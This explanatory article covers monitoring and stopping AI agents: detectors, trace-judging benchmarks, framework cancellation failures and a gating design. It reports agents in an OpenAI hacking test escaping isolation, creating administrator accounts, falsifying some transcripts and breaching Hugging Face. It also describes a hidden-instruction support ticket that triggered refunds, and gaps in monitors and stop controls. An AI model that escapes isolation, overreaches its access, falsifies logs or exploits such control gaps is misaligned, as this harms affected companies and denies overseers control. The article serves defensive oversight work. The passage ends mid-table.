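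The gate also has to be somewhere the agent can't bypass it. Crane wants services to require confirmation before destructive operations, in a form that an agent can't complete by itself. A token with narrower permissions would also have helped, since PocketOS needed this one only to manage web addresses. Crane says Railway didn't offer such tokens, while Abdelwahab says it did but didn't make the choice obvious enough.

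Services can also delay some irreversible actions so that people have time to cancel them. Since the incident, Railway has delayed deletions through its API by 48 hours too. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so under the new rule he would have had almost two days left to cancel the deletion.

If an overseer could detect the problem in the refund run from the model's answer at 5.5 seconds, an automatic stop with the 75-second delay would be too late to prevent the email but in time to prevent the refund. A stop that also needed a five-minute decision would take effect after 380.5 seconds, more than two minutes after the run ended. The reviewer at the approval gate can prevent the refund without reacting quickly, because the payment waits for the decision.

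## From recorded data to an alarm

An automatic stop can help only after a detector has found a problem. A detector is a program that reads part of the agent's record, during the run or afterwards, and raises an alarm when something is wrong. An operator can build one in four ways.

| Detector | Input | Output | Delay | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a metric | Token counts, durations, error rates | The number that passed its limit | Up to the export interval, often a minute | Almost nothing | Misses harm that barely changes the number |
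| Rule on a sequence of actions | Tool names, their order, sometimes arguments | The rule and the steps that broke it | Seconds, or none if the harness checks before acting | Little computing, but engineers have to write and maintain the rules | Misses whatever nobody anticipated |
| Comparison with past runs | Features of this run and of earlier ones | A score for how unusual the run is | Often until much of the run is over | A stored history that someone keeps up to date | Flags harmless novelty and accepts familiar faults |
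| Language model that reads the trace | The text of prompts, answers and tool results | A verdict with an explanation | Seconds to minutes | Tens of thousands of tokens or more for a long trace | Overlooks or misplaces errors in long traces |

### Thresholds and rules

A threshold compares one number with a limit. A token limit for single runs misses an agent that refunds customers who never asked, because each run looks normal. Counting refunds across runs can help, but only if someone thinks to do it beforehand. If a company normally issues about 40 refunds an hour, for example, an alarm at 80 would catch this agent.

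A rule describes which actions may follow which. For the refund agent, a rule might allow an email about a refund only after the refund has succeeded. The run in the earlier example breaks this rule. If the detector reads exported spans and the harness exports them every 5 seconds, the alarm comes at most 5 seconds after the email. This is too late to stop the email, but early enough for the reviewer to learn that the customer already expects the money. If the harness applies the rule before it executes each tool call, it can hold the email until the refund has succeeded.

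A similar rule, that the agent must book a new appointment before cancelling the old one, would have caught the rescheduling agent that cancelled too early. Both rules need the names of the tools, which OpenTelemetry recommends recording but does not require. They also raise false alarms, for example when an employee has already paid a refund by hand and the agent only has to confirm it.

### Comparison with past runs

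An operator who doesn't want to write rules can estimate from earlier runs how often each action follows each other action. Let *p*(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> | *a*<sub>*i*−1</sub>) be the share of earlier cases in which action *a*<sub>*i*</sub> came directly after action *a*<sub>*i*−1</sub>. One simple score for a run of *n* actions is then

*U* = −(1/*n*) Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> | *a*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

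An action with a probability of one half adds 1 to the sum, and an action with a probability of one in a thousand adds almost 10. Dividing by *n* keeps long runs from scoring high merely for their length, but it also makes a single rare action harder to detect in them. One such action raises the score of a 10-step run by about 1, but that of a 1,000-step run by only 0.01. An operator who worries about single harmful actions can base the alarm on the run's rarest step instead of the average, but this causes more false alarms in long runs.

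More seriously, this measure can't detect a mistake the agent has always made. If the refund agent has always emailed customers before the refund, an early email looks normal, and only a run with the correct order would look strange. When the operator deploys a new version of the agent, nearly everything it does may look unusual until the operator has collected enough new runs.

### A language model as the reader

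A second language model, often called a judge, can read the trace and assess whether the agent did what its user wanted. It can catch faults that no rule covers, such as an email that misstates the refund amount, and generate an explanation of its verdict for the person who receives the alarm.

Reading logs takes many tokens, however. A single session of a programming agent may produce a log of more than 10,000 lines, according to *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2026). In that study, models read the traces of agents that operated simulated apps and wrote down lessons for later attempts. Claude Opus used 124,000 tokens per analysis when it read the raw logs, and 43,000 when software had first condensed each log into an overview with pointers to the full text. Agents that used the lessons from the overviews did slightly better than before.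 Reading 100,000 runs a day would therefore take 12.4 billion tokens from raw logs or 4.3 billion from overviews. A judge that only raises alarms writes less, so it might use fewer tokens.

The delay depends on when the judge runs. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's Codex, another model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions before Codex executes it, and blocks risky calls or asks the user to confirm them. This can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for each verdict. A judge that reads traces after a run has finished adds no delay, but it can't prevent harm in that run.

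The trace may also lack information the judge needs. In their survey of agent logging, Wang and colleagues conclude that even detailed logs do not necessarily contain sufficient evidence. For example, a judge may see that the refund agent paid a customer $50, but it can't tell whether company policy allowed the payment unless it also has the policy.

### Ten harmful runs in 100,000

When harmful runs are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. Suppose a company has 100,000 runs a day, 10 of them harmful, and its detector catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it catches 9 harmful runs and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. If a person needs 10 minutes to check each alarm, one day's alarms take 168 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for 21 people.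 People who find nothing wrong in 99 cases out of 100 may well stop looking carefully.

More generally, let π be the share of runs that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful runs that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it flags. The share of alarms that are true is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

Here π is 0.0001, so the false-alarm rate *f* matters far more than the catch rate *s*.

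| Detector | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Two detectors in a row, each catching 90% and wrongly flagging 1% | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |

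The last row shows why operators might combine methods. A detector that uses little compute checks every run, and a second one that uses more checks only the 1,009 runs that the first flagged. If the second detector is a language model reading raw logs, it processes about 125 million tokens a day instead of 12.4 billion. The calculation in that row assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes. If both react to long runs, for example, the language model will confirm many of the false alarms. It also never receives the harmful run that the first detector missed.

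### Tests of fault-finding in traces

Researchers test a judge's reliability by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) published such a test for Patronus AI, which sells AI evaluation tools. They collected 148 traces with 1,987 spans. Some came from a team of agents answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark, others from a single agent fixing software faults from SWE-bench. The researchers gave the programming agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors. Four experts marked 841 errors and recorded the location, type and severity of each. They needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace, three to four times the time assumed for checking an alarm in the calculation above.

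Eight models then tried to find the same errors, each reading a whole trace at once. Joint accuracy, the strictest score, requires a model to identify both the span and the type of an error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the programming traces. Length was one obstacle, as scores fell when traces grew longer. The programming traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, which exceeded the input limits of three models.

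The judges were sometimes better at rating a whole run than at identifying the individual errors in it. On the research traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.74, even though its joint accuracy was only 4.7%. An overall verdict may be enough to raise an alarm, but someone deciding what to stop or repair also needs to know where the error is.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for finding the mistake that made a team of agents fail. It has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An agent's error at a given step is "decisive" if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would have made the failed run succeed. If a run has several such errors, the earliest counts. Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations, and each was unsure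 about 15% to 30% of them.

Models read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half they judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step where the error occurred. On failures of Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

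In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (May 2026), Madvil, Dym and colleagues repeated the TRAIL test with newer models. They also tested a framework from their employer, Deepchecks, in which GPT-5.4 judges each model call and tool call separately. Other checks cover the whole agent, such as whether it kept repeating a failed call. The table shows the share of flagged spans that experts had also marked ("location") and the share where the error type also matched ("joint").

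| Judge | Research traces: location | Research traces: joint | Programming traces: location | Programming traces: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), whole trace | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 33.6% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 25.9% | 8.7% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

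All three newer models scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro when they read a whole trace at once, although Madvil and colleagues had left out the traces that didn't fit into the models' context windows, including more than a fifth of the programming traces. The newer models did name the types of error in the programming traces better than the 2025 models did. Stronger models have appeared since May, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

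Splitting up the reading helped much more than changing the model. One of the research traces shows why the framework needs both kinds of check. An agent was supposed to take two numbers from a YouTube video but invented them. Both the checks on single spans and the checks on the whole agent caught the invented answer. Only the span checks caught a wrongly formatted tool call, and only the whole-agent checks caught the poor search and the repeated failures. The span checks would also suit live monitoring, because a judge can start on each span as soon as it arrives.

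These scores come from a vendor's test of its own product. The vendor used an extra model to translate the product's verdicts into TRAIL's categories, a step the other judges didn't need. The location score also ignores errors that the judge never flagged. The scores are not a reliable guide to live use until an independent team has repeated the test.

Neither benchmark can be used to estimate the false-alarm rate, which is the figure an operator needs most. Every log in Who&When is a failure, and 144 of the 148 TRAIL traces contain at least one error. In live use, though, most runs will have nothing seriously wrong. Checking spans one by one could make false alarms more common, because the Deepchecks framework by default marks a run as failed if any of its spans fails. TRAIL's traces average about 13 spans. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of harmless spans, independently of each other, it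 would flag about 12% of harmless runs of that length, or about 12,000 false alarms a day for an operator with 100,000 such runs.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during ExploitGym, an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

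OpenAI's technical report describes three alerts, all connected with Artifactory, an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages.

| Alert | What had happened | Who responded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a systematic search for reachable network services | On-call response staff | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop |
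| 5 July | Artifactory had become unavailable the evening before, after days of heavy agent activity | Incident responders | Found that agents had gained administrator access, took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual identity-related requests from internal Artifactory roles | Incident responders, later teams across the company | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs and investigated |

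The alert of 27 June was a true alarm, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The responders found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages. Letting the run continue was the mistake. Another team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

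Revoking the credentials on 5 July solved the problem only briefly. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory with tighter access and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC). The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's list of key events contains no new alert until 19 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The alert of 19 July came at 12:03, and nobody at OpenAI had reason to connect it with Hugging Face yet. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, whereas the earlier exposure example assumed a five-minute decision. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account.

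On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. The two companies could connect the events only by comparing their records. That day, OpenAI also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked new ExploitGym runs. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models that had driven the attack. On 29 July, they shut down one more version they had missed.

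The record was hard to read even afterwards. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". They spent roughly $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided for free. They found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read.

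### OpenAI's monitoring changes

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. They covered many training runs and most internal use of programming agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack began. OpenAI claims its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

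The claim is plausible, since agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it rests on a test done in hindsight. For its review of the incident, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to find the specific behaviour it already knew had occurred, and it published no false-alarm rate with the claim. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, considers such monitoring of little practical use because detecting a problem in one run is different from raising useful alarms across millions of runs.

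The objection is weaker for this attack because so many agents took part. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If 700 of 50,000 agents joined the attack, the detector from the calculation above would produce 630 true alarms and about 490 false ones. More than half of the alarms would be true, and many would point to the same activity. A lone agent that does something harmful once would still be hard to find.

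OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. For the more capable Astra models, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor that works in stages, which should limit computing power and false alarms. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

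OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitor has identified a concern. The most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Even if everyone meets these targets, an hour may pass before the pause. That is still much faster than on 19 July, but an agent that makes a tool call every 5 seconds could make 720 calls in that time.

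The rule also means that responders who are unsure should stop the run, at least after the most serious alerts from the new monitor. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. That alert came from a separate security tool, so the rule might not cover a similar one. If most of the alerts covered by the rule turn out to be false, it will interrupt a lot of harmless research, which may tempt staff to dismiss alerts too quickly.

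To address the gaps between teams and systems, OpenAI is also setting a common minimum of monitoring for its research systems, including networks and access rights, and adding sensors to individual machines and tripwires that no legitimate program should touch. It is defining which signals staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. Its engineers are building tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.

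## Stop, pause and timeout commands inside agent frameworks

A command to halt a run usually has to pass through the harness before it reaches the tool that is about to act. Many developers build their harness with an agent framework, a library that supplies the loop, the interface to tools, and controls such as approval gates, cancellation and timeouts. In most frameworks, clicking "Stop" only starts a series of requests, and each piece of code along the way has to check for the request and act on it. The agent may therefore keep acting after the click, when the operator expects nothing more to happen.

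### From the click to the tool

Suppose the refund agent's operator clicks "Stop" on a dashboard. The command then goes through four stages:

1. The dashboard sends a cancellation request, with the run's identifier, to the server where the harness is running.
2. The harness finds the task that is executing the run and marks it for cancellation.
3. The task notices the mark when it next reaches a point where it can react, such as a wait for the model's answer.
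4. The task passes the cancellation on to the tool it has called, if the tool has a way to receive it. The tool ends early only if its own code checks for cancellation.

The Model Context Protocol documentation for Ruby tool servers describes what programmers call cooperative cancellation. The library does not forcibly end a tool's code. It passes the tool an object that a long-running tool has to check periodically. If the tool's author left out the check, the tool runs until it finishes.

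Tools that run on separate threads are especially hard to stop. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program executes alongside others. Many tools use blocking code, which occupies its thread until, for example, a payment service replies. If the harness ran such a tool on its main thread, it couldn't respond to a stop command until the blocking code finished. Frameworks therefore often run blocking tools on worker threads. The harness can then respond to the operator, but it can't stop the tool, because Python has no supported way to kill a running thread from outside, and an abrupt end could leave a file half written. When the harness cancels the task, it only stops waiting for the thread, which keeps running.

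In the refund run, the payment tool is active from 245.5 to 246.7 seconds. Suppose it rechecks the order before sending the payment request, and the operator clicks "Stop" during that check.

| Time (s) | Operator's side | Worker thread |
|---|---|---|
| 245.5 | The dashboard shows an active run | Starts the refund tool and checks the order |
| 245.9 | The operator clicks "Stop" | Still checking |
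| 246.0 | The dashboard shows "Run cancelled" | Still checking |
| 246.4 | | Sends the payment request |
| 246.7 | | Receives confirmation of the payment |

The message at 246.0 seconds is correct in that the harness has ended its part of the run, but the customer still gets the refund. The confirmation may also be lost, because the task waiting for it no longer exists. The trace could then show a cancelled tool call and no refund.

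### Four promises and six frameworks

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a single-author preprint from July, tested how far the controls in popular frameworks meet operators' expectations. He wrote these expectations down as four promises:

- **Approval.** While a run waits for a person's decision, none of its gated actions takes effect.
- **Rejection.** An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
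- **Resume.** When the run continues after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
- **Cancellation and timeout.** Once the caller has learned that the run has stopped, none of its actions takes effect.

Khan derives these promises from the names of the controls, the frameworks' documentation and developer guides, because no framework's documentation formally guarantees them. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". This sounds like a pause of the whole run, but a developer could also read it as a pause of one branch. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch between expectation and behaviour, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

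For each test, Khan wrote a minimal program with ordinary functions in place of a model, so the results depend only on the framework. The program logged the point after which the tool could no longer undo each action. He decided beforehand what would count as a failure. Every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

| Framework | Does a parallel action run during an approval pause? | Does an action repeat on resume? | Does an action take effect after cancellation? | Does an action take effect after a timeout? |
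|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | On a worker thread, yes; in asynchronous code, no | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | On a worker thread, yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | On a worker thread, yes; in asynchronous code, no | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | On a worker thread, yes; in asynchronous code, no | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Not applicable | Not tested | Yes | No, but the timeout error comes late, after the action |
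| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, even in asynchronous code | Yes |

All six frameworks failed at least one test. CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has acted, so it has no approval pause to test. In the other five, a parallel action ran during the pause, so a later rejection could not prevent it. These five represent four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph.

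### A parallel action during the approval pause

Khan calls the first failure a "sibling leak". In the refund run, the parallel action is the email to the customer about a refund that the reviewer may still reject.

A faster reviewer could not prevent this. In each step, LangGraph runs every branch that is ready, waits for all of them, and only then returns control to the program that can deliver the reviewer's decision. By then, the parallel action has taken effect. Khan tested five pause lengths, from zero to two seconds, 20 times each, and the action went through in every run.

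He also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate and up to three actions, to find out which actions the pause holds back. During the pause, all 577 actions due on parallel branches in the same step as the gate still ran. The pause held back all 363 actions that came after the gate on its own path and all 331 actions on parallel branches that were due in a later step. LangGraph's pause therefore takes effect from the next step.

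Developers who design the workflow themselves can put the email after the approval on the same path, so that it goes out only if the reviewer agrees. Putting the email in a later step of another branch is less safe, because it will wait for the decision but may then go out even if the reviewer rejects it. Developers can't rely on the workflow's layout this way if the model chooses which tools to call together.

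### How often models create the risky plan

Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, to measure how often they make such plans. Each task involved one consequential action and two harmless lookups, and he counted how often a model requested the action and at least one lookup in the same answer. He then had live models drive a real LangGraph workflow on the three tasks that had produced the most such plans.

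| Model | Risky plans, all ten tasks | Live runs in which the action took effect during the pause, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (two versions) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

The percentages count only runs in which the model called the consequential tool, and they vary widely between tasks. GPT-4o made the risky plan in 75% of its runs on a clean-up task but never on a transfer task, where Claude made it in 34%. The rate also depends on the service used to access the model. Llama made such plans in almost no runs through one reseller but in 8% through another.

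Of the 1,200 live runs, 215 (18%) leaked, but this rate is not a good estimate for operators' own systems. Khan used the three most productive tasks and put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. With that layout, every risky plan led to a leak, which he concedes was predictable from his earlier tests. Judging by the 363 cases in the random workflows, LangGraph would have held the action back if the approval had come directly before it on the same path, and only the harmless lookups would have run. The live runs confirm how the framework behaves with real models, but they provide little evidence of how often developers build workflows with this weakness.

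Khan recorded 431 answers with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on ordinary episodes of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The models often looked things up in parallel, but then usually made changes one at a time. None of the 71 answers that included a gated action also included a harmless lookup.

The exceptions matter more for the refund agent, because its plan combines two changes, an email and a payment. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 answers with gated actions, while Claude never did. On five other tasks that each needed two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Khan chose those tasks for this purpose, but τ-bench's own solutions also need at least two changes in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024,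 and newer models may combine actions more or less often.

Attackers can also get a model to make the risky plan. When a support ticket contained hidden instructions to issue a refund, four models made the plan in 121 of 400 runs, 95 of them with GPT-4o. In all 121, the refund went through during the pause.

Khan searched public issue trackers for real cases and confirmed 13 reports of related failures: five about parallel approval requests, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None describes a parallel action that took effect while a person was still deciding, so for now the evidence for this failure comes from experiments. Anyone affected may not have noticed, or may have blamed the tool.

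### Repeated actions and late effects

An action can happen twice when a framework resumes a paused run by restarting the step that contains the approval request. Suppose one step emails a customer that a refund is under review, asks a reviewer for approval, and then pays the refund. When the reviewer approves, LangGraph restarts the step from the beginning, so the customer receives the email again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behavior, but a developer who misses that page will probably not learn about it until a customer reports the duplicate email.

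The Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid the repetition by saving the results of completed work, and LlamaIndex restores the progress of each step. LangGraph users can avoid it by putting the email in its own step. In Khan's 1,000 random workflows, LangGraph restarted the approval step every time, but each action with its own step took effect exactly once.

Whether a tool still has effects after a cancellation depends on details that an operator can't see. In three of the Python frameworks, a tool written as asynchronous code stopped cleanly, but a tool that did the same work on a worker thread carried on. The same asynchronous logic also carried on in LangGraph.js, which runs on Node, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser, because Node can't interrupt an asynchronous operation that has already started. An operator who cancels several agents with the same button could therefore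 get different results.

Timeouts cause a similar problem. Suppose the refund tool times out after one second and the payment takes 1.2 seconds. The harness reports a timeout, and 0.2 seconds later the payment goes through. An agent that reads the error may request the refund again, and the customer will receive two refunds unless the payment service detects the duplicate.

The frameworks handle timeouts differently. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, and the action still took effect after the deadline. CrewAI reported the timeout only when the tool had finished. The operator was not misled about the order of events, but had to wait past the deadline and couldn't prevent the action. The OpenAI SDK rejects timeouts for synchronous tools, which it couldn't cancel. This may annoy developers, but they learn about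 the limitation before they deploy the agent.

Khan considers the parallel action during an approval pause the most serious of these failures because it defeats the purpose of asking a person. A late effect after cancellation or a timeout is usually limited to the one action already in progress. That action may still be a large payment, so operators should check what a cancelled tool did before assuming it did nothing.

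### Fixing the framework or replacing it

According to Khan, as of July 2026 LangGraph's maintainers had merged a partial fix for single approval requests and, in January, closed three bugs in the handling of parallel ones. One maintainer had also filed an issue, still open as a proposed enhancement, about steps with two pending approvals. These steps restart after the first decision because the framework doesn't store which request the decision belongs to.

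Khan reported another LangGraph fault. If the program crashes while saving its state, it may repeat a completed action on recovery, depending on the computer. Several developers reproduced the duplicate action on different systems. Three proposed code changes would make LangGraph save an action's result before saving the new state. The test results apply to particular versions, so operators should repeat the relevant tests after each update.

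Another option is to move the agent to a durable-execution engine, which keeps a journal of completed operations so a program can recover from a crash without repeating them. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a well-known durable-execution engine. To check whether actions would repeat, he shut down the program executing the run, delivered the approval, and let a new program rebuild the run from the journal. The earlier action took effect only once.

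Temporal alone did not prevent the other failures. A parallel action took effect while the run was waiting for approval, though nothing in Temporal's documentation suggests that the action would wait. An operation that exceeded its time limit still finished after the caller received the timeout.

Cancellation worked only if the developer had added heartbeats to the operation, because Temporal delivers a cancellation to a running operation only through them. An operation with heartbeats received the cancellation and stopped without taking effect, while the same operation without them took effect after the caller had learned of the cancellation. A company that moves to Temporal gets protection from repeated actions immediately, but its developers still have to add heartbeats to long operations and arrange for parallel actions to wait.

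### A gate in front of every side effect

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has three options during an approval pause. It can make every other side effect wait, which is slower. It can let some side effects proceed, as the tested frameworks do. Or it can check each action just before it takes effect, using a component that the framework's branch scheduling can't bypass. This component could be part of the framework, but a separate one can protect agents built with several frameworks and doesn't depend on fixes from each framework's maintainers.

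His own version, SoundGate, is a separate program. Before a tool acts on the outside world, it sends SoundGate the run's identifier, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this action once, refuse it as a duplicate.
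3. If a reviewer has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a reviewer decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The key has to stay the same when a framework repeats an action and differ between separate actions. For a refund, it could contain the order number. If the tool generates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't detect a repeat. If two different refunds share a key, the gate blocks the second one, which is inconvenient but doesn't move any money.

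In the refund run, the gate would help only if the developer marked both the email and the refund as needing approval. Otherwise it would release the email at 5.5 seconds, just as the framework did. The reviewer also decides on each action separately, so rejecting the refund would leave the email pending. If the reviewer approved both, the email could still go out before the payment succeeded, so the operator would still need a rule that the refund must succeed before the email is sent.

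SoundGate also can't recall an action after releasing it. In the stopped-payment timeline, the tool would have to ask for permission immediately before sending the payment request at 246.4 seconds, when the gate would refuse because the operator had already cancelled the run. If the tool asked when it started, at 245.5 seconds, the gate would release the payment before the operator clicked "Stop".

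In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure he had measured in the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs leaked when their actions went through it. It also worked with Temporal. To check whether the gate would obstruct legitimate work, he ran 20 τ-bench episodes with it and 20 without, approving every change immediately. The gate released all 20 requested changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change, in episodes that lasted 30 to 40 seconds.

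If the gate's decisions must survive a crash, the gate has to write them to disk before it responds. This takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds per action, and in this mode the gate handled about 12,000 actions per second from 128 simultaneous clients. These delays are short compared with the time a network request or a person's decision takes. Actions that need approval could wait indefinitely, but Khan shows that a small additional program can reject them automatically after a time limit.

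The code that connects a tool to the gate is only 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript. Finding every tool that needs it is harder. The gate's protection depends on what Khan calls complete mediation, which means that every side effect has to pass through the gate. A single tool that a developer forgot to connect can act without permission.

Operators can enforce part of this condition through the operating system. Khan restricted the tools' network access to the gate, so the system refused connections from any tool that skipped it. A tool that someone forgot to connect to the gate would cause a visible error instead of an unapproved payment. Network restrictions don't stop a command from deleting local files, so an operator has to restrict file access separately. If the gate is down, the connected tools have to refuse their actions, which is safer for payments but also stops ordinary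 work.

Khan checked the gate's core logic with formal proofs and compared the running code with his model of it across 12 million random operations. This work exposed two faults, one of which could have released the same action twice. The proofs don't establish that a company has connected all its tools, or that a reviewer will make the right decision. Khan tested both the frameworks and the gate, so the results for the gate in particular need independent confirmation.

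### What MCP and A2A promise about cancellation

If a tool or another agent runs on a different server, the harness has to send the cancellation over a protocol. MCP and A2A (the protocol for communication between agents) both let a client request cancellation, but neither guarantees that the work will stop.

When a client cancels an ordinary tool call, a June 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that the server stop processing, but allows it to ignore the cancellation if the call "cannot be cancelled". Depending on the type of connection, the client cancels by sending a notification or by closing the response stream. If the client cancels by closing the stream, the server has to treat any disconnection as a cancellation, so it cannot distinguish a network failure from a stop command.

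The client receives no confirmation of whether the cancellation worked. The draft recommends that the server not answer a cancelled call and that the client ignore any late answer. This keeps late results from disrupting the client's software, but it can also hide the only message showing that a payment went through. An operator who cancels a refund should therefore check the payment service's records, or at least have the harness log late answers before discarding them.

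Longer work can run as an MCP task. Under *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the server returns a task identifier instead of a result, and the client periodically asks for the task's status, which can be "working", "input_required", "completed", "failed" or "cancelled". In the November 2025 version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2025), the server answered a cancellation request with the task's final state. Under the new rules, it returns only an empty acknowledgement, and the task may still end in a state other than "cancelled", according to the Model Context Protocol documentation.

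To learn the outcome, a client has to keep checking the task's status after it sends the cancellation. The proposal only recommends checking until the task has ended or the client has tried to cancel it, so a client that follows it literally may never learn that the refund went through. The client also can't wait too long to check, because the server may delete the task once its stated lifetime has passed.

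Clients can no longer look up a lost task identifier, because the revision of 28 July 2026 removed the method for listing tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards. Chang and McCaffrey considered such a list unsafe where a server can't tell which tasks belong to which client. They recommend that clients save the identifiers in permanent storage. If an operator kills a harness that kept them only in memory, the tasks may continue on the server, and nobody can use the protocol to find and cancel them. If the harness still responds, it's safer to cancel the tasks before killing it.

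A2A has the same basic limitation. It specifies an attempt to cancel a task and doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work has ended (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*). The software company Redpanda documents a command, *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, that asks an agent to cancel a task and then prints the resulting state. If the task has already finished, the command prints its final state unchanged, so the operator at least learns that the cancellation came too late.

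A "canceled" state in an A2A reply doesn't always mean that the task has stopped. Agno makes a framework whose agents other programs can reach through A2A. According to Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, its server returns this state to acknowledge a cancellation request, and the program doing the work may still be running. The server can also record a cancellation before the run has started.

| Cancelled work | What the client receives | What the client still doesn't know |
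|---|---|---|
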